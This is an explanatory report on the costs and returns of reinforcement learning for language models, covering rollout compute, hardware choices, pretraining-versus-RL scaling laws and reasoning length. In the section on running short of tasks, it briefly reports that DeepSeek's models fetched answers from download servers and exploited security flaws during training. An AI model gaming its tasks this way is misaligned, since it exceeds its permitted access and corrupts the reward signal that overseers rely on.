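Generating a token takes about 2N FLOP and training on it takes about 6N. If the lab trains once on every token it generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOP. Its share of the chip time is much larger, because decode uses the chips' arithmetic units poorly. At 5% utilisation for generation and 30% for updates, chip time is proportional to 2N ÷ 0.05 = 40N for generation and 6N ÷ 0.30 = 20N for updates, so generation takes two thirds of the total.

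For the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples and a rollout of 10,000 tokens, the cost on H200s, using their 16-bit peak, is:

| Work | FLOP | Utilisation | Chip-seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 5% | 28 |
| Update | 4.2 × 10¹⁵ | 30% | 14 |
| Both | 5.6 × 10¹⁵ | 13% | 42 |

At $2 per chip-hour, the rollout costs about 2.4 cents. The 100,000 H200s from the previous example could generate and train on about 18 billion such rollouts in 90 days if they were never idle. The assumed generation speed is about 350 tokens a second per chip, a fifth of the ceiling calculated earlier for H200 servers, so 5% is plausible for a working system.

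Outsiders rarely know the real utilisation. Denain and Wu give two ranges for RL as a whole, 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The next table shows what these ranges would mean for the same rollout if updates always ran at 30% utilisation.

| Utilisation of the whole run | Utilisation of generation | Generation's share of chip time | Cost of the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
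| 20% (top of the text's range) | 10% | 50% | 1.6 cents |
| 10% (top of the appendix's range) | 3.3% | 75% | 3.1 cents |
| 5% (bottom of the text's range) | 1.4% | 88% | 6.3 cents |
| 1% (bottom of the appendix's range) | 0.3% | 97% | 31 cents |

The midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale is 10% in the main text and about 3% in the appendix, so the estimated cost of a typical run differs by roughly a factor of three depending on which range is used.

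In systems that generate first and update afterwards, generation takes about half to nine tenths of each step. Qin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Seer*, report 63% to 87% for three workloads at Moonshot AI, the Chinese lab behind the Kimi models. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports 49% with ordinary answers and 58% with long reasoning chains for a 32-billion-parameter model. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RollArt*, used chips at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, to train an 8-billion-parameter model to repair software. Generation took 54% of the step time, updates took 23%, and starting the software environments took 15%.

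*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a run with 20 servers generating rollouts and 8 updating the model, in which the updating servers still spent 75% of their time waiting for rollouts. The report says generation used about five times as much compute as updates. Counting only the time the updating servers were working gives a ratio of ten, and the same method does reproduce the report's ratio of 14 for its smaller model.

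### Long rollouts and stale weights

If every update waits for the whole batch, the longest rollout determines how long the step takes. In Qin and colleagues' Moonshot workloads, outputs ranged from a few hundred tokens to 96,000. At 50 tokens a second, a 96,000-token rollout takes 32 minutes, and a lab can't shorten that much by adding chips, because each token depends on the one before it. Near the end of the step, a few long rollouts occupy machines that could be generating hundreds. This phase took nearly half of the generation time in one of the workloads. In the traces that *BatchGen* (2026) examines, the period when eight or fewer rollouts remained took 30% to 80% of generation time. Spreading those rollouts over the idle chips at lower precision reduced generation time by only 5% to 10%.

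Another remedy is to stop the slowest rollouts once enough others in their group have finished. The system in *TAILROLL* (2026) does this and also moves work between machines, which shortened steps by 21% to 22% without reducing the reward the model earned in training. But the slowest rollouts are usually the longest, so a lab that drops too many of them may train its model to end its reasoning early. Qin and colleagues keep every rollout and change the order in which they are generated. Rollouts for the same task tend to have similar lengths, so their system generates one early, uses its length to predict the others' and starts the longest groups first. Together with faster decoding and better load balancing, this raised generation throughput by 44% to 104%.

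In asynchronous RL, the machines generating rollouts keep using the weights they have instead of waiting for the update, so some of the rollouts in each batch come from an older version of the model. *ReFlow* (2026) calls the resulting trade-off a staleness dilemma, because a small allowed lag still leaves chips idle and a large one makes training unstable.

The best lag seems to depend on the task. Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and got the best results when updates could run up to eight steps ahead of generation. The model reached about the same final performance sooner than with a less continuous method. Gao and colleagues trained on tasks with many turns and settled on a lag of one version. Allowing a lag of up to six versions made steps at most 1.22 times as fast, and even a lag of two slowed the model's progress late in training. Qin and colleagues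 prefer to avoid stale weights because stale weights make a run harder to reproduce and debug.

Asynchronous generation also fills the first batches with short rollouts, because those finish first. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report on a later DeepSeek model, describes a training system that can discard some of these early short rollouts and ignores tokens generated with weights that are too old.

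A rollout may also stop halfway because a machine fails or another job needs the chips. On DeepSeek's cluster, the scheduler can take chips from any job at any time. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a rollout service designed for this, which logs each token as soon as the model generates it. When the scheduler interrupts a job, the service pauses, saves the KV cache of each unfinished rollout and later continues from the same token. If a hardware failure destroys the cache, the service rebuilds it with one prefill over the logged tokens, which takes far less chip time than decoding them again.

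Restarting interrupted rollouts from scratch would waste chip time and bias the training. Suppose each 1,000 tokens carries a 1% chance of interruption. A 1,000-token rollout would finish uninterrupted 99% of the time, but a 50,000-token rollout only about 60% of the time. Short rollouts would therefore make up too much of the training data, and the model would learn to write less. With a log like DeepSeek's, a lab could run RL on its serving chips during quiet hours and return them when demand picks up, without losing work or distorting the data.

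### Chips for generating and chips for updating

Generating rollouts mostly needs memory bandwidth, while updating the model needs fast arithmetic, so a lab with two kinds of chip can give each the work it does best. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AReaL-Hex*, training models of up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics. At rental prices of $1.85 an hour for an H20 and $5.28 for an H800, the H20 generated 2.72 times as many tokens per dollar as the H800, and the H800 trained on 3.12 times as many tokens per dollar as the H20. A mix of 24 chips of each type ran 1.49 to 2.67 times as fast as 32 H800s or 88 H20s, either of which costs about the same to rent as the mix.

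Other cheap chips can generate rollouts. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) combines H800s with two cheaper accelerators, the BI-V150 and the A910X. Some of its authors work at StepFun, a Chinese lab. The table lists each chip's specifications divided by its hourly cost. The H20's cost is an estimate based on the price ratio in Yan and colleagues' work.

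| Chip | Cost per hour | Bandwidth per dollar (TB/s) | 16-bit PFLOP/s per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | $0.70 | 5.7 | 0.21 |
| BI-V150 | $0.22 | 3.6 | 0.44 |
| A910X | $0.67 | 2.9 | 0.47 |
| H800 | $2.00 | 1.7 | 0.49 |

All three cheaper chips offer more bandwidth for the money than the H800. The BI-V150 and the A910X are weaker on long contexts because each has less memory and bandwidth than an H800. The researchers' scheduler therefore keeps large batches of short rollouts on these two and moves the long ones to chips with high bandwidth. It raised decode throughput by up to 48% over the best alternative tested.

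For agents, H800s can be better value than H20s. Gao and colleagues compared six H20s with two H800s, which cost about the same. On mathematics tasks with fewer than five turns, the H20s needed 49% to 79% of the H800s' time. On a game with 20 to 100 turns, the H800s needed as little as 53% of the H20s' time, because the model had to process new input at every turn and prefill took up most of the time. A lab should therefore time its own tasks on both chips before deciding where to run them.

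The ratio of generating chips to updating chips also has to match the split of work between them. In the two-thirds example, a lab would need two generating chips for every updating chip. Alibaba used five for every updating chip on a cluster of more than 3,000 chips, and its updating chips were still idle for up to 62% of a step while they waited for rollouts. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's training system doesn't need a ratio because generation and updates take turns on the same chips, which works well if the chips are good at both.

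The chips that generate rollouts can also be far from the chips that update the model. *RollArt* linked its H800 and H20 clusters with 200-gigabit Ethernet. Sending the 61 GB of weights for a 32-billion-parameter model would have held up generation for 157 seconds per step, but running the transfer in the background cut the delay to less than ten seconds. Each rollout is only a few megabytes. Chips too scattered to join a pretraining run can therefore still generate rollouts, provided each site can hold a copy of the model.

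H20s and similar chips are a good addition for a lab that already has some H800s or H200s for updates and whose tasks involve long answers and few turns. A lab with neither kind of chip, or with mostly many-turn agent tasks, would do better with chips that have both high bandwidth and high arithmetic throughput.

### Dividing a fixed RL budget

In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (July 2026), Wilhelm and Kao asked whether to spend a fixed RL budget on a larger model, more rollouts, more updates or better feedback. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with two rollouts of up to 2,048 tokens for each problem. To save compute, they left the original weights unchanged and trained small sets of added weights, called LoRA adapters. They varied the size of the adapters and the number of steps. A budget that covered 140 steps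 for the smallest model covered only 30 for the largest.

They also compared simple rules for scoring answers with a process reward model, a second model that scores the intermediate steps of a solution. The best runs spent about 72% of their FLOP on updates when they used the rules, and about 44% when a 7-billion-parameter process reward model scored a 3-billion-parameter model.

These percentages are weak evidence about the best split, because they result almost entirely from how the study counts FLOP. It counts an update with adapters as about 85% of a full one. With the usual constants and one update per rollout, the update takes 5.1N FLOP and generation takes 2N, so updates account for 72% of the total in any such run. Adding a 7-billion-parameter scorer lowers that share to about 43%. Wilhelm and Kao warn that the lower share doesn't mean that models need less learning when a process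 reward model scores them.

The accuracy results don't settle the question either. The best runs for the five scoring systems got between 69.8% and 71.4% on 500 test problems, and chance alone produces differences of about two percentage points in a test of that size. The researchers also fitted curves to predict the reward from the split, but predicting the same reward for every split gave a smaller error. The use of groups of two is a further limitation because, with right-or-wrong scoring, at least half of such groups should contain two equal scores and provide no training signal. The study does show that model size and training length have to be chosen together, and that a total in FLOP doesn't show how a lab used its budget. However, it measures compute only in FLOP, and at the utilisation rates used above, updates that take 72% of the FLOP take 30% of the chip time.

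There is better evidence on how many rollouts to generate for each task. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 H200-hours to test this on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The best number of rollouts per task grew with the compute budget, then levelled off. On the easier problems it levelled off at about 512, although they tested up to 2,048, and on the harder ones it did so sooner. They expect such a limit whenever the model and the set of problems stay the same.

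### When more accelerators would not help

Adding chips to generate rollouts speeds up a run only if the chips that update the model are waiting for rollouts and nothing else is holding the rollouts up. For agents, the bottleneck is often the CPUs that run their code. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that gives each of DeepSeek's agents a sandbox, an isolated environment in which to run programs. One unit has about 160 servers with 30,000 CPU cores in total, and at its peak it runs 380,000 sandboxes at once, or about 13 per core. This is possible because most sandboxes are idle while the model writes. Idle sandboxes still occupy memory, and the unit has only about 0.7 GB per sandbox, so memory can run out long before processing power does.

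At Alibaba, Gao and colleagues found that failures in starting rollout environments lengthened the average training step from 366 to 513 seconds. These failures affected about one in ten steps in production. Adding accelerators would only have left more of them waiting. Better storage for the environments' files fixed most of the problem.

Scoring can waste accelerators too. In one of the Alibaba tests, four H800s reserved for a scoring model were busy only 7.4% of the time. In another, the researchers moved scoring to a shared service and used the four freed chips to generate rollouts, which cut generation time from 158 to 77 seconds.

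A lab can also run short of tasks. DeepSeek kept its training method almost unchanged for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and attributes essentially all of the improvement from this stage to more, more varied and more reliably scored tasks. Producing these tasks also takes a good deal of compute. For each programming task, one agent designs the problem and its tests, another builds the environment, several try to solve it, and another checks the result for errors and shortcuts. The checking matters because DeepSeek's models have obtained answers from software download servers and exploited security flaws during training. Using more chips to train on a task with such a loophole only teaches the model to exploit it.

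## Comparing more reinforcement learning with a larger pretraining run

Once a lab knows how much compute a rollout takes, it can work out how many rollouts its new chips would produce. It then has to estimate how much those rollouts would improve the model, and whether a larger pretraining run on the same chips would improve it more. Researchers have fitted a curve to each kind of training, and recently to the two together.

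### What extra pretraining buys

Pretraining lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token in text it has not seen. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens. It is known as the Chinchilla law, after a model they trained to test it:

L = E + a ÷ Nᵅ + b ÷ Dᵝ.

E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, and they shrink as the model and its training text grow. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that for language, α is about 0.34 and β about 0.28.

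Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6ND operations, so a lab with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model only by using less text. Under the formula, the best model size grows as the budget to the power of 0.45, and the best amount of text grows as the budget to the power of 0.55. With both at their best values, the reducible loss scales as the budget to the power of −0.15, so ten times the compute removes about 30% of it.

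The 100,000 H200s from the earlier examples could supply 36 times the compute used to train the 70-billion-parameter model. If a lab could find enough good text, it could use that compute to train a model of about 350 billion parameters on 107 trillion tokens, and the reducible loss would be 42% lower.

Labs no longer choose model sizes this way. The Chinchilla rule of thumb was 20 training tokens per parameter, while the 70-billion-parameter model in the example gets more than 200. Smaller models trained on more text are cheaper to serve. The 350-billion-parameter model would cost five times as much per token read or written. More RL doesn't change the cost per token, although it often makes the answers longer.

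A lower loss is only useful if it leads to a better finished model. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the AI coding tool company Cursor, describes a direct test of this. Cursor gave a 30-billion-parameter model three different amounts of extra pretraining on code, then put each version through the same fine-tuning and RL. The versions with lower loss earned more reward after the same number of RL steps. The evidence is thin because it covers only three versions of one model, but the model is large enough for practical use.

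### The S-shaped curve of an RL run

RL on a given model brings slow gains at first, then fast ones, then almost none. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL experiments and fitted this curve to the results:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)ᴮ).

R is pass@1, the probability that a single attempt is correct, after RL compute C. R₀ is its value at the start, and A is the ceiling it would approach with unlimited RL. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The formula applies to one model and one set of training tasks.

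For their longest run, which trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, the fit gave a ceiling of about 65% and B = 1.7. The table uses those two values and an invented starting point of 20% and an invented midpoint of 5,000 GPU-hours.

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Pass@1 | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20.9% | 0.9 points |
| 5,000 | 42.5% | 21.6 points |
| 50,000 | 64.1% | 21.6 points |
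| 500,000 | 65.0% | 0.9 points |

A lab that had measured only the middle two rows might expect the next tenfold increase to add another 21.6 points, but it would add less than one. The value of more RL therefore depends on how far along the curve the model already is.

The curve can be useful for forecasting. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. A power law, which researchers use for pretraining, wrongly predicted a ceiling of 100% when fitted to the same data. Three repeated runs gave ceilings within about two percentage points of each other. However, the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the forecasts are less informative about other kinds of work.

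Training methods differ in their ceiling, the score at which they level off. In one comparison, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher final score, and larger batches had a similar effect. Some methods that score best in a short trial therefore do worse in a long run, so a lab should fit the whole training curve before it commits a shipment of chips.

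Starting RL from a better model also helps. A larger mixture-of-experts model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's best result with one-sixth of the RL compute, and its performance ceiling was much higher. A better or larger pretrained model changes the curve of performance against RL compute, whereas more RL moves a model along its existing curve.

### A joint law from chess models

Measuring how pretraining changes the returns to RL requires repeating both stages many times, which is too expensive with large language models, so Shen and colleagues used chess. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 52 billion tokens of human games. They then used worked examples to fine-tune the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing one. Finally, they ran RL on chess puzzles using GRPO, with a score of 1 if every move in the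 solution was right and 0 otherwise. The RL runs covered four of the sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters), each with several amounts of pretraining, for 36 combinations in all.

The results fit a joint law:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log C_RL − log C_ref).

Here R is pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, L is the pretraining loss, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C_RL is the RL compute. Logarithms are base 10. C_ref is a fixed reference amount of RL compute, 10²⁰ FLOP. The function f(L) is the score a model reaches with that much RL, and it depends only on the loss. The gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute is g.

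With the constants that Shen and colleagues report, f(L) = 0.031 + 130 × e^(−12.85L), so lowering the loss from 0.50 to 0.48 raises the predicted score from 24% to 30%. The gain g depends mostly on the number of pretraining tokens. Pretraining on ten times as many tokens adds between 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL, while model size has a smaller effect. Extra pretraining therefore raises the score at a given amount of RL and also makes further RL more productive.

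The law has no ceiling because most of the runs ended before their curves flattened, and a straight line fits the middle of an S-curve well enough. The ten runs with the 20-million-parameter model got far enough to show their ceilings, which ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for versions with lower pretraining loss.

Shen and colleagues combined the law with a Chinchilla formula fitted to their chess models to find the best way to divide a total compute budget. The predicted best share for RL rose from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million. The measured runs showed the same trend: for the 20-million-parameter model, the best RL share rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at larger ones. When the budget is small, the model is too weak to learn much from RL, so nearly all the compute should go to pretraining. As the budget grows, each further unit of pretraining reduces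 the loss by less, and RL becomes the better use of additional compute. Missing the best split by a few percentage points barely changes the predicted score.

However, pass@16, the probability that at least one of sixteen attempts is correct, stayed nearly flat during RL in the larger models and sometimes fell slightly. More pretraining was therefore often the better way to raise it.

### From chess to a frontier lab

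In their one test outside chess, the researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text, and ran RL from 14 checkpoints. As in chess, checkpoints with lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, and those trained on more text improved faster. The test used only one model size, so it supports the form of the law but doesn't show the best split between pretraining and RL.

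There are good reasons not to apply the 28% to a large language model. In chess, β is 0.68, more than twice its value for language, so extra training data lowers the loss much faster and the best split is bound to differ. The chess models also have a vocabulary of 81 tokens and a perfect checker for every move. The largest budget in the search was 10²¹ FLOP, and the H200 shipment would deliver about 230,000 times that in 90 days. The law's predictions already get worse over a much shorter extrapolation. When Shen and colleagues left out all the 680-million-parameter runs and predicted them from the smaller models, the typical error was 4.8 percentage points, about three times the error for any other size.

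The shares are also of operations, but a lab has to budget chip time. If RL runs at 10% utilisation and pretraining at 30%, both within the ranges Epoch AI assumes, RL takes 54% of the chip time when it uses 28% of the FLOP, and 43% when it uses 20%.

A lab could reuse the method more safely than the reported numbers. It could pretrain a few small models on its own data, run its own RL recipe from several checkpoints of each, and fit the same law to the results. Before trusting the law, the lab should fit it without the largest model and check that it predicts that model's results.

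### Whether RL adds new abilities

The flat pass@16 scores bear on a long-running dispute over whether RL can teach a model to solve new problems. Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that base models match or beat their RL-trained versions when both get many attempts at each problem. In their view, RL mostly sharpens the model, making it more likely to give answers it could already give. Others have found that longer RL training lets a model solve problems it previously couldn't. Shen and colleagues point out that a lab should put more compute into pretraining if RL only sharpens the model, and more into RL if it can lead the model to new solutions.

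Pass@1 can rise while the range of problems a model can solve shrinks. Suppose a model solves problem X on 50% of its attempts and problem Y on 2%. After RL, it solves X on 90% of attempts and never solves Y. Its average pass@1 rises from 26% to 45%. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the old model would almost certainly solve both, and the new one only X.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found both outcomes in the same experiments. They trained two models of 12 and 14 billion parameters with RL on 48,000 mathematics problems and gave them up to 1,024 attempts at each test problem. Most often, and especially in mathematics, pass@1 rose while pass@1024 fell. But both rose on BoxNet, a planning task that the 14-billion-parameter model rarely solved before RL, with pass@1 going from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming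 problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024 on one programming test.

The researchers also compared the strategies that the 14-billion-parameter model used before and after RL, with 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy that was absent from the 16 earlier answers to the same question. These strategies may not be new to the model, because one that it uses 5% of the time would be missing from a sample of 16 answers in 44% of cases. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies is enough to widen or narrow the range of problems it solves.

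On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the chess models already preferred. On hard ones, it raised some correct moves from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. Cursor reports a better result on realistic programming tasks, where the average score and the best score out of several attempts both rose throughout the RL run. Its developers never repeated a task and moved to harder ones as training went on, which may have helped.

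The evidence does not support a general claim that RL only sharpens abilities the base model already has. Where a base model fails almost every time, making a rare success common is very useful, whether or not it counts as a new ability. If users see one answer, pass@1 is the right measure, and RL clearly raises it. The distinction matters more for a lab that generates hundreds of attempts and checks them automatically, as it might for mathematical proofs. That lab should look at pass@k (the same measure for k attempts) and may gain more from pretraining. Pretraining also limits how much a model can learn from RL, since a group of rollouts that all fail provides no training signal.

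### Ord's argument that RL scales poorly

In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, argued that labs had already had most of the cheap gains from RL. His argument has five steps:

1. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of scores on AIME, an American mathematics contest. With 100 times as much RL, the score went from about 33% to 66%. With 100 times as much inference, it went from about 20% to 80%.
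2. The RL line is half as steep. A rise from 20% to 80% would therefore take 10,000 times as much RL, compared with 100 times as much inference.
3. Later models fit the pattern. A chart from the launch of o3 shows scores rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL. On other tests, o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, and o3 about three times as many to match GPT-5.
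4. Earlier estimates put a 100-fold increase in training compute on a par with a 1,000-fold increase in inference. It would then take 1,000,000 times as much RL to equal 100 times as much pretraining, which is roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next.
5. RL was a bargain anyway, because it started so small that a tenfold increase hardly changed the total cost of training. After RL has caught up with pretraining, the next tenfold increase makes the whole of training 5.5 times as expensive, each later one costs nearly the full ten times, and another million-fold increase is out of reach.

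The fifth step is arithmetic. The second is rounded, since gaining 33 points per 100-fold increase would mean about 4,300 times as much RL, not 10,000. In the third, the GPT-5 comparison is circular, because Ord infers that GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3 from the result that figure is supposed to explain. The comparison between o1 and o3 is better. Khatri and colleagues also put that increase in RL at more than tenfold, and SemiAnalysis reports that o1, o3 and GPT-5 all started from the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, better pretraining can't account for the gains.

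Ord adds that poor scaling is consistent with how little a model learns from RL, which provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. But a constant disadvantage would only move the curve to the right on a logarithmic chart, without changing its slope. Longer rollouts could make the curve less steep, because if rollouts lengthen in proportion to the number of training steps, 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps.

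Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds to the argument about the slopes. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, each chart has only a few points, and such trends often depend on details outsiders don't know. The slope also depends on the RL method. Khatri and colleagues found that their best recipe had a slope more than twice as steep as GRPO's, though they used far less compute than OpenAI. Epoch AI thinks it likely that RL methods and tasks have improved considerably since o3, partly because OpenAI had little reason to economise while RL was a small part of its costs.

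The conclusion would change if the RL lines were twice as steep as Ord reads them. Then 100 times as much RL would match 100 times as much inference, and matching 100 times as much pretraining would take 1,000 times as much RL, instead of the million times in his fourth step.

Epoch AI agrees with Ord that more inference is often cheaper than more RL for a task the model can already solve by thinking longer. RL is worth more on tasks that the model could not solve with any amount of inference, which a comparison of slopes on a single test misses. Both Epoch AI and Ord extrapolate along straight lines, but Khatri and colleagues' curves flatten.

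### How much RL a model has already had

The price of more RL depends on how much the lab has already done. If a lab has spent r times as much compute on RL as on pretraining, increasing the RL tenfold multiplies its total training compute by

(1 + 10r) ÷ (1 + r).

A tenfold increase in RL raises the total by about 9% if RL was 1% of pretraining (r = 0.01). The total becomes 1.8 times as large if RL was 10% of pretraining, and 5.5 times as large if the two were equal.

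Published or reported figures place several models on this scale. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training (fine-tuning and RL together) and 2.664 million GPU-hours of pretraining. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model built on V3, used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL. For DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek put the post-training budget at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI showed a chart that Ord interprets as meaning that RL and pretraining used about the same amount of compute.

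| Model | RL or post-training compared with pretraining | Effect of a tenfold increase on total training compute |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2% (all post-training) | 1.02 times |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% | 1.3 times |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | more than 10% (all post-training) | more than 1.8 times |
| Grok 4 | about 100% | 5.5 times |

The first two rows are in GPU-hours and the third is in cost. RL's share would be smaller if measured in operations. The best split for the chess models used 28% of total training compute, measured in FLOP, for RL. That equals 39% of pretraining compute, which is between the figures for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.

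It is harder to tell how GPT-5's training compute was split between pretraining and post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model because extra compute improved the model more there than in pretraining. Epoch AI illustrates this with hypothetical costs, in which $2 million of new-style post-training could make a model with $20 million of pretraining as good as an older one with $200 million of pretraining. Post-training is 10% of pretraining in this example, but that ratio is not an estimate for GPT-5. Ord guessed in October 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not yet using as much compute for RL as for pretraining but were probably close.

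RL compute could not have kept growing at its early pace for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that it grew tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pretraining compute, RL would catch up in eight months. After that, it could keep growing at the same rate only if the lab's whole training budget grew almost as fast.

In 2026 the clearest disclosures come from Cursor, which builds on models that others have pretrained. According to Digital Applied, a web-marketing firm, Cursor used more compute to post-train Composer 1.5 than was used to pretrain its base model. Creeta, in *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, reads the launch graphic as showing that Cursor's own further training took about 85% of Composer 2.5's total compute. That training includes extra pretraining on code as well as RL, so the share for RL alone must be lower.

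To scale up RL, Cursor needed more tasks as well as more compute. *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) reports that the model came to solve most of its training problems during RL, and that Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. Cursor also announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute. One would expect this from a lab whose base model had begun to limit what RL could achieve, though Cursor may have wanted its own base model for other reasons.

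### Putting the H200 shipment to either use

At the 13% utilisation worked out earlier for generation and updates together, the 100,000 H200s would deliver about 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP of RL in 90 days. Pretraining the 70-billion-parameter model took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If its RL so far took a tenth of that, the new chips could raise the total amount of RL 160-fold. They could instead be used for a pretraining run 35 times as large as the original, with about 3% of the chip time held back to repeat the old RL programme on the bigger model.

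The table compares more RL with a larger pretraining run for three starting points. The last two columns show how much RL would have to increase to match the gain from the larger run, first with Ord's exchange rate and then with an RL line twice as steep.

| RL so far, compared with pretraining | Increase in RL on the existing model | Increase in pretraining | Worth as much as this increase in RL (Ord) | The same, with twice the slope |
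|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 times | 36 times | 49,000 times | 220 times |
| 10% | 160 times | 35 times | 44,000 times | 210 times |
| 100% | 17 times | 26 times | 19,000 times | 140 times |

On Ord's figures, the lab should choose pretraining in every row. With the steeper RL slope, RL is much better if the lab has done little of it, the two are close if RL compute is 10% of pretraining compute, and pretraining is better if RL compute already matches it. It is therefore worth measuring a lab's own RL slope before dividing a shipment of chips, and a few short runs from the existing model would use only a tiny part of the chip time.

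The table assumes straight-line trends, but a 160-fold increase in RL on one model would very likely hit a performance ceiling or run out of tasks, which favours pretraining. But the existing model costs a fifth as much per token to serve as the larger one would, and with RL the lab can release an improved version after any number of steps instead of waiting for the run to finish.

A lab that receives a small shipment has little reason to pretrain a new model from scratch. About 2,700 H200s would need the full 90 days to repeat the original pretraining run, and the result would match the existing model except for any improvements from better data or methods. The same chips could instead increase the existing model's RL compute about fivefold, from 10% of its pretraining compute to 53%. The lab could also continue pretraining the model on new text before RL, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, an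 open model from Moonshot AI.

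## Estimating what longer reasoning buys

A lab can also use new chips to improve a model's answers without changing its weights. It can let the model write a longer reasoning chain, have it attempt each problem many times, or have several copies work together on one task. Researchers call these methods test-time compute. Each method eventually stops producing gains.

### Longer reasoning chains

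Longer reasoning lets a model divide a problem into steps, check its work and try another approach. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash to follow an effort setting from 1 to 100. The RL reward included a penalty per reasoning token that shrank exponentially as the setting rose, so the model learned to reason longer at higher settings. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports scores at several settings. Going from 25 to 100 takes about 2.5 times as many output tokens.

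| Test | Effort 25 | Effort 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight reasoning tests | 67.1% | 76.3% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 66.0% | 74.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 82.4% | 90.6% |

Reasoning settings between 60 and 80 reach most of the top accuracy with less than half the tokens used at 100. The last step to 100 makes agents' runs 1.6 to 1.8 times as long and adds very little accuracy. If a lab made 100 its default, more than half of the tokens it generated would go towards the last few points of accuracy.

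The best reasoning length depends on the problem's difficulty. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The model did best with about 1,000 tokens on the easiest problems and about 7,500 on the hardest. Accuracy was lower for very long chains, at 54.2% for those of 6,000 to 8,000 tokens and 47.3% for those of 12,000 to 16,000. The paper interprets this as overthinking.

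Hard problems produce long chains, so long chains would be wrong more often even if the extra reasoning did no harm. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) separates the effect of difficulty from the effect of extra reasoning in smaller models. Accuracy among unfinished chains falls after about 2,000 tokens, and the paper attributes this to the mix of chains that remain, since the easy problems have finished by then. Such a decline is therefore a poor reason to cut every chain short.

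Some chains are still worth stopping. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) found that accuracy on MATH-500 and the easier GSM8K levels off early, while many chains on AIME never reach a conclusion, however many tokens they get. The paper also trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations to predict early which chains would finish.

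The most useful evidence on current models is *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon et al., 2026), which tested eight models at every effort level. On tasks that a model could solve at all levels, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6-sol on SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, the average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. The model made 28.4 calls per task instead of 14.7, and each call had to process a growing history. Switching reasoning off didn't reliably save money. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.6-luna needed 21.5 calls with reasoning off, instead of 5.4, and cost 4.6 times as much.

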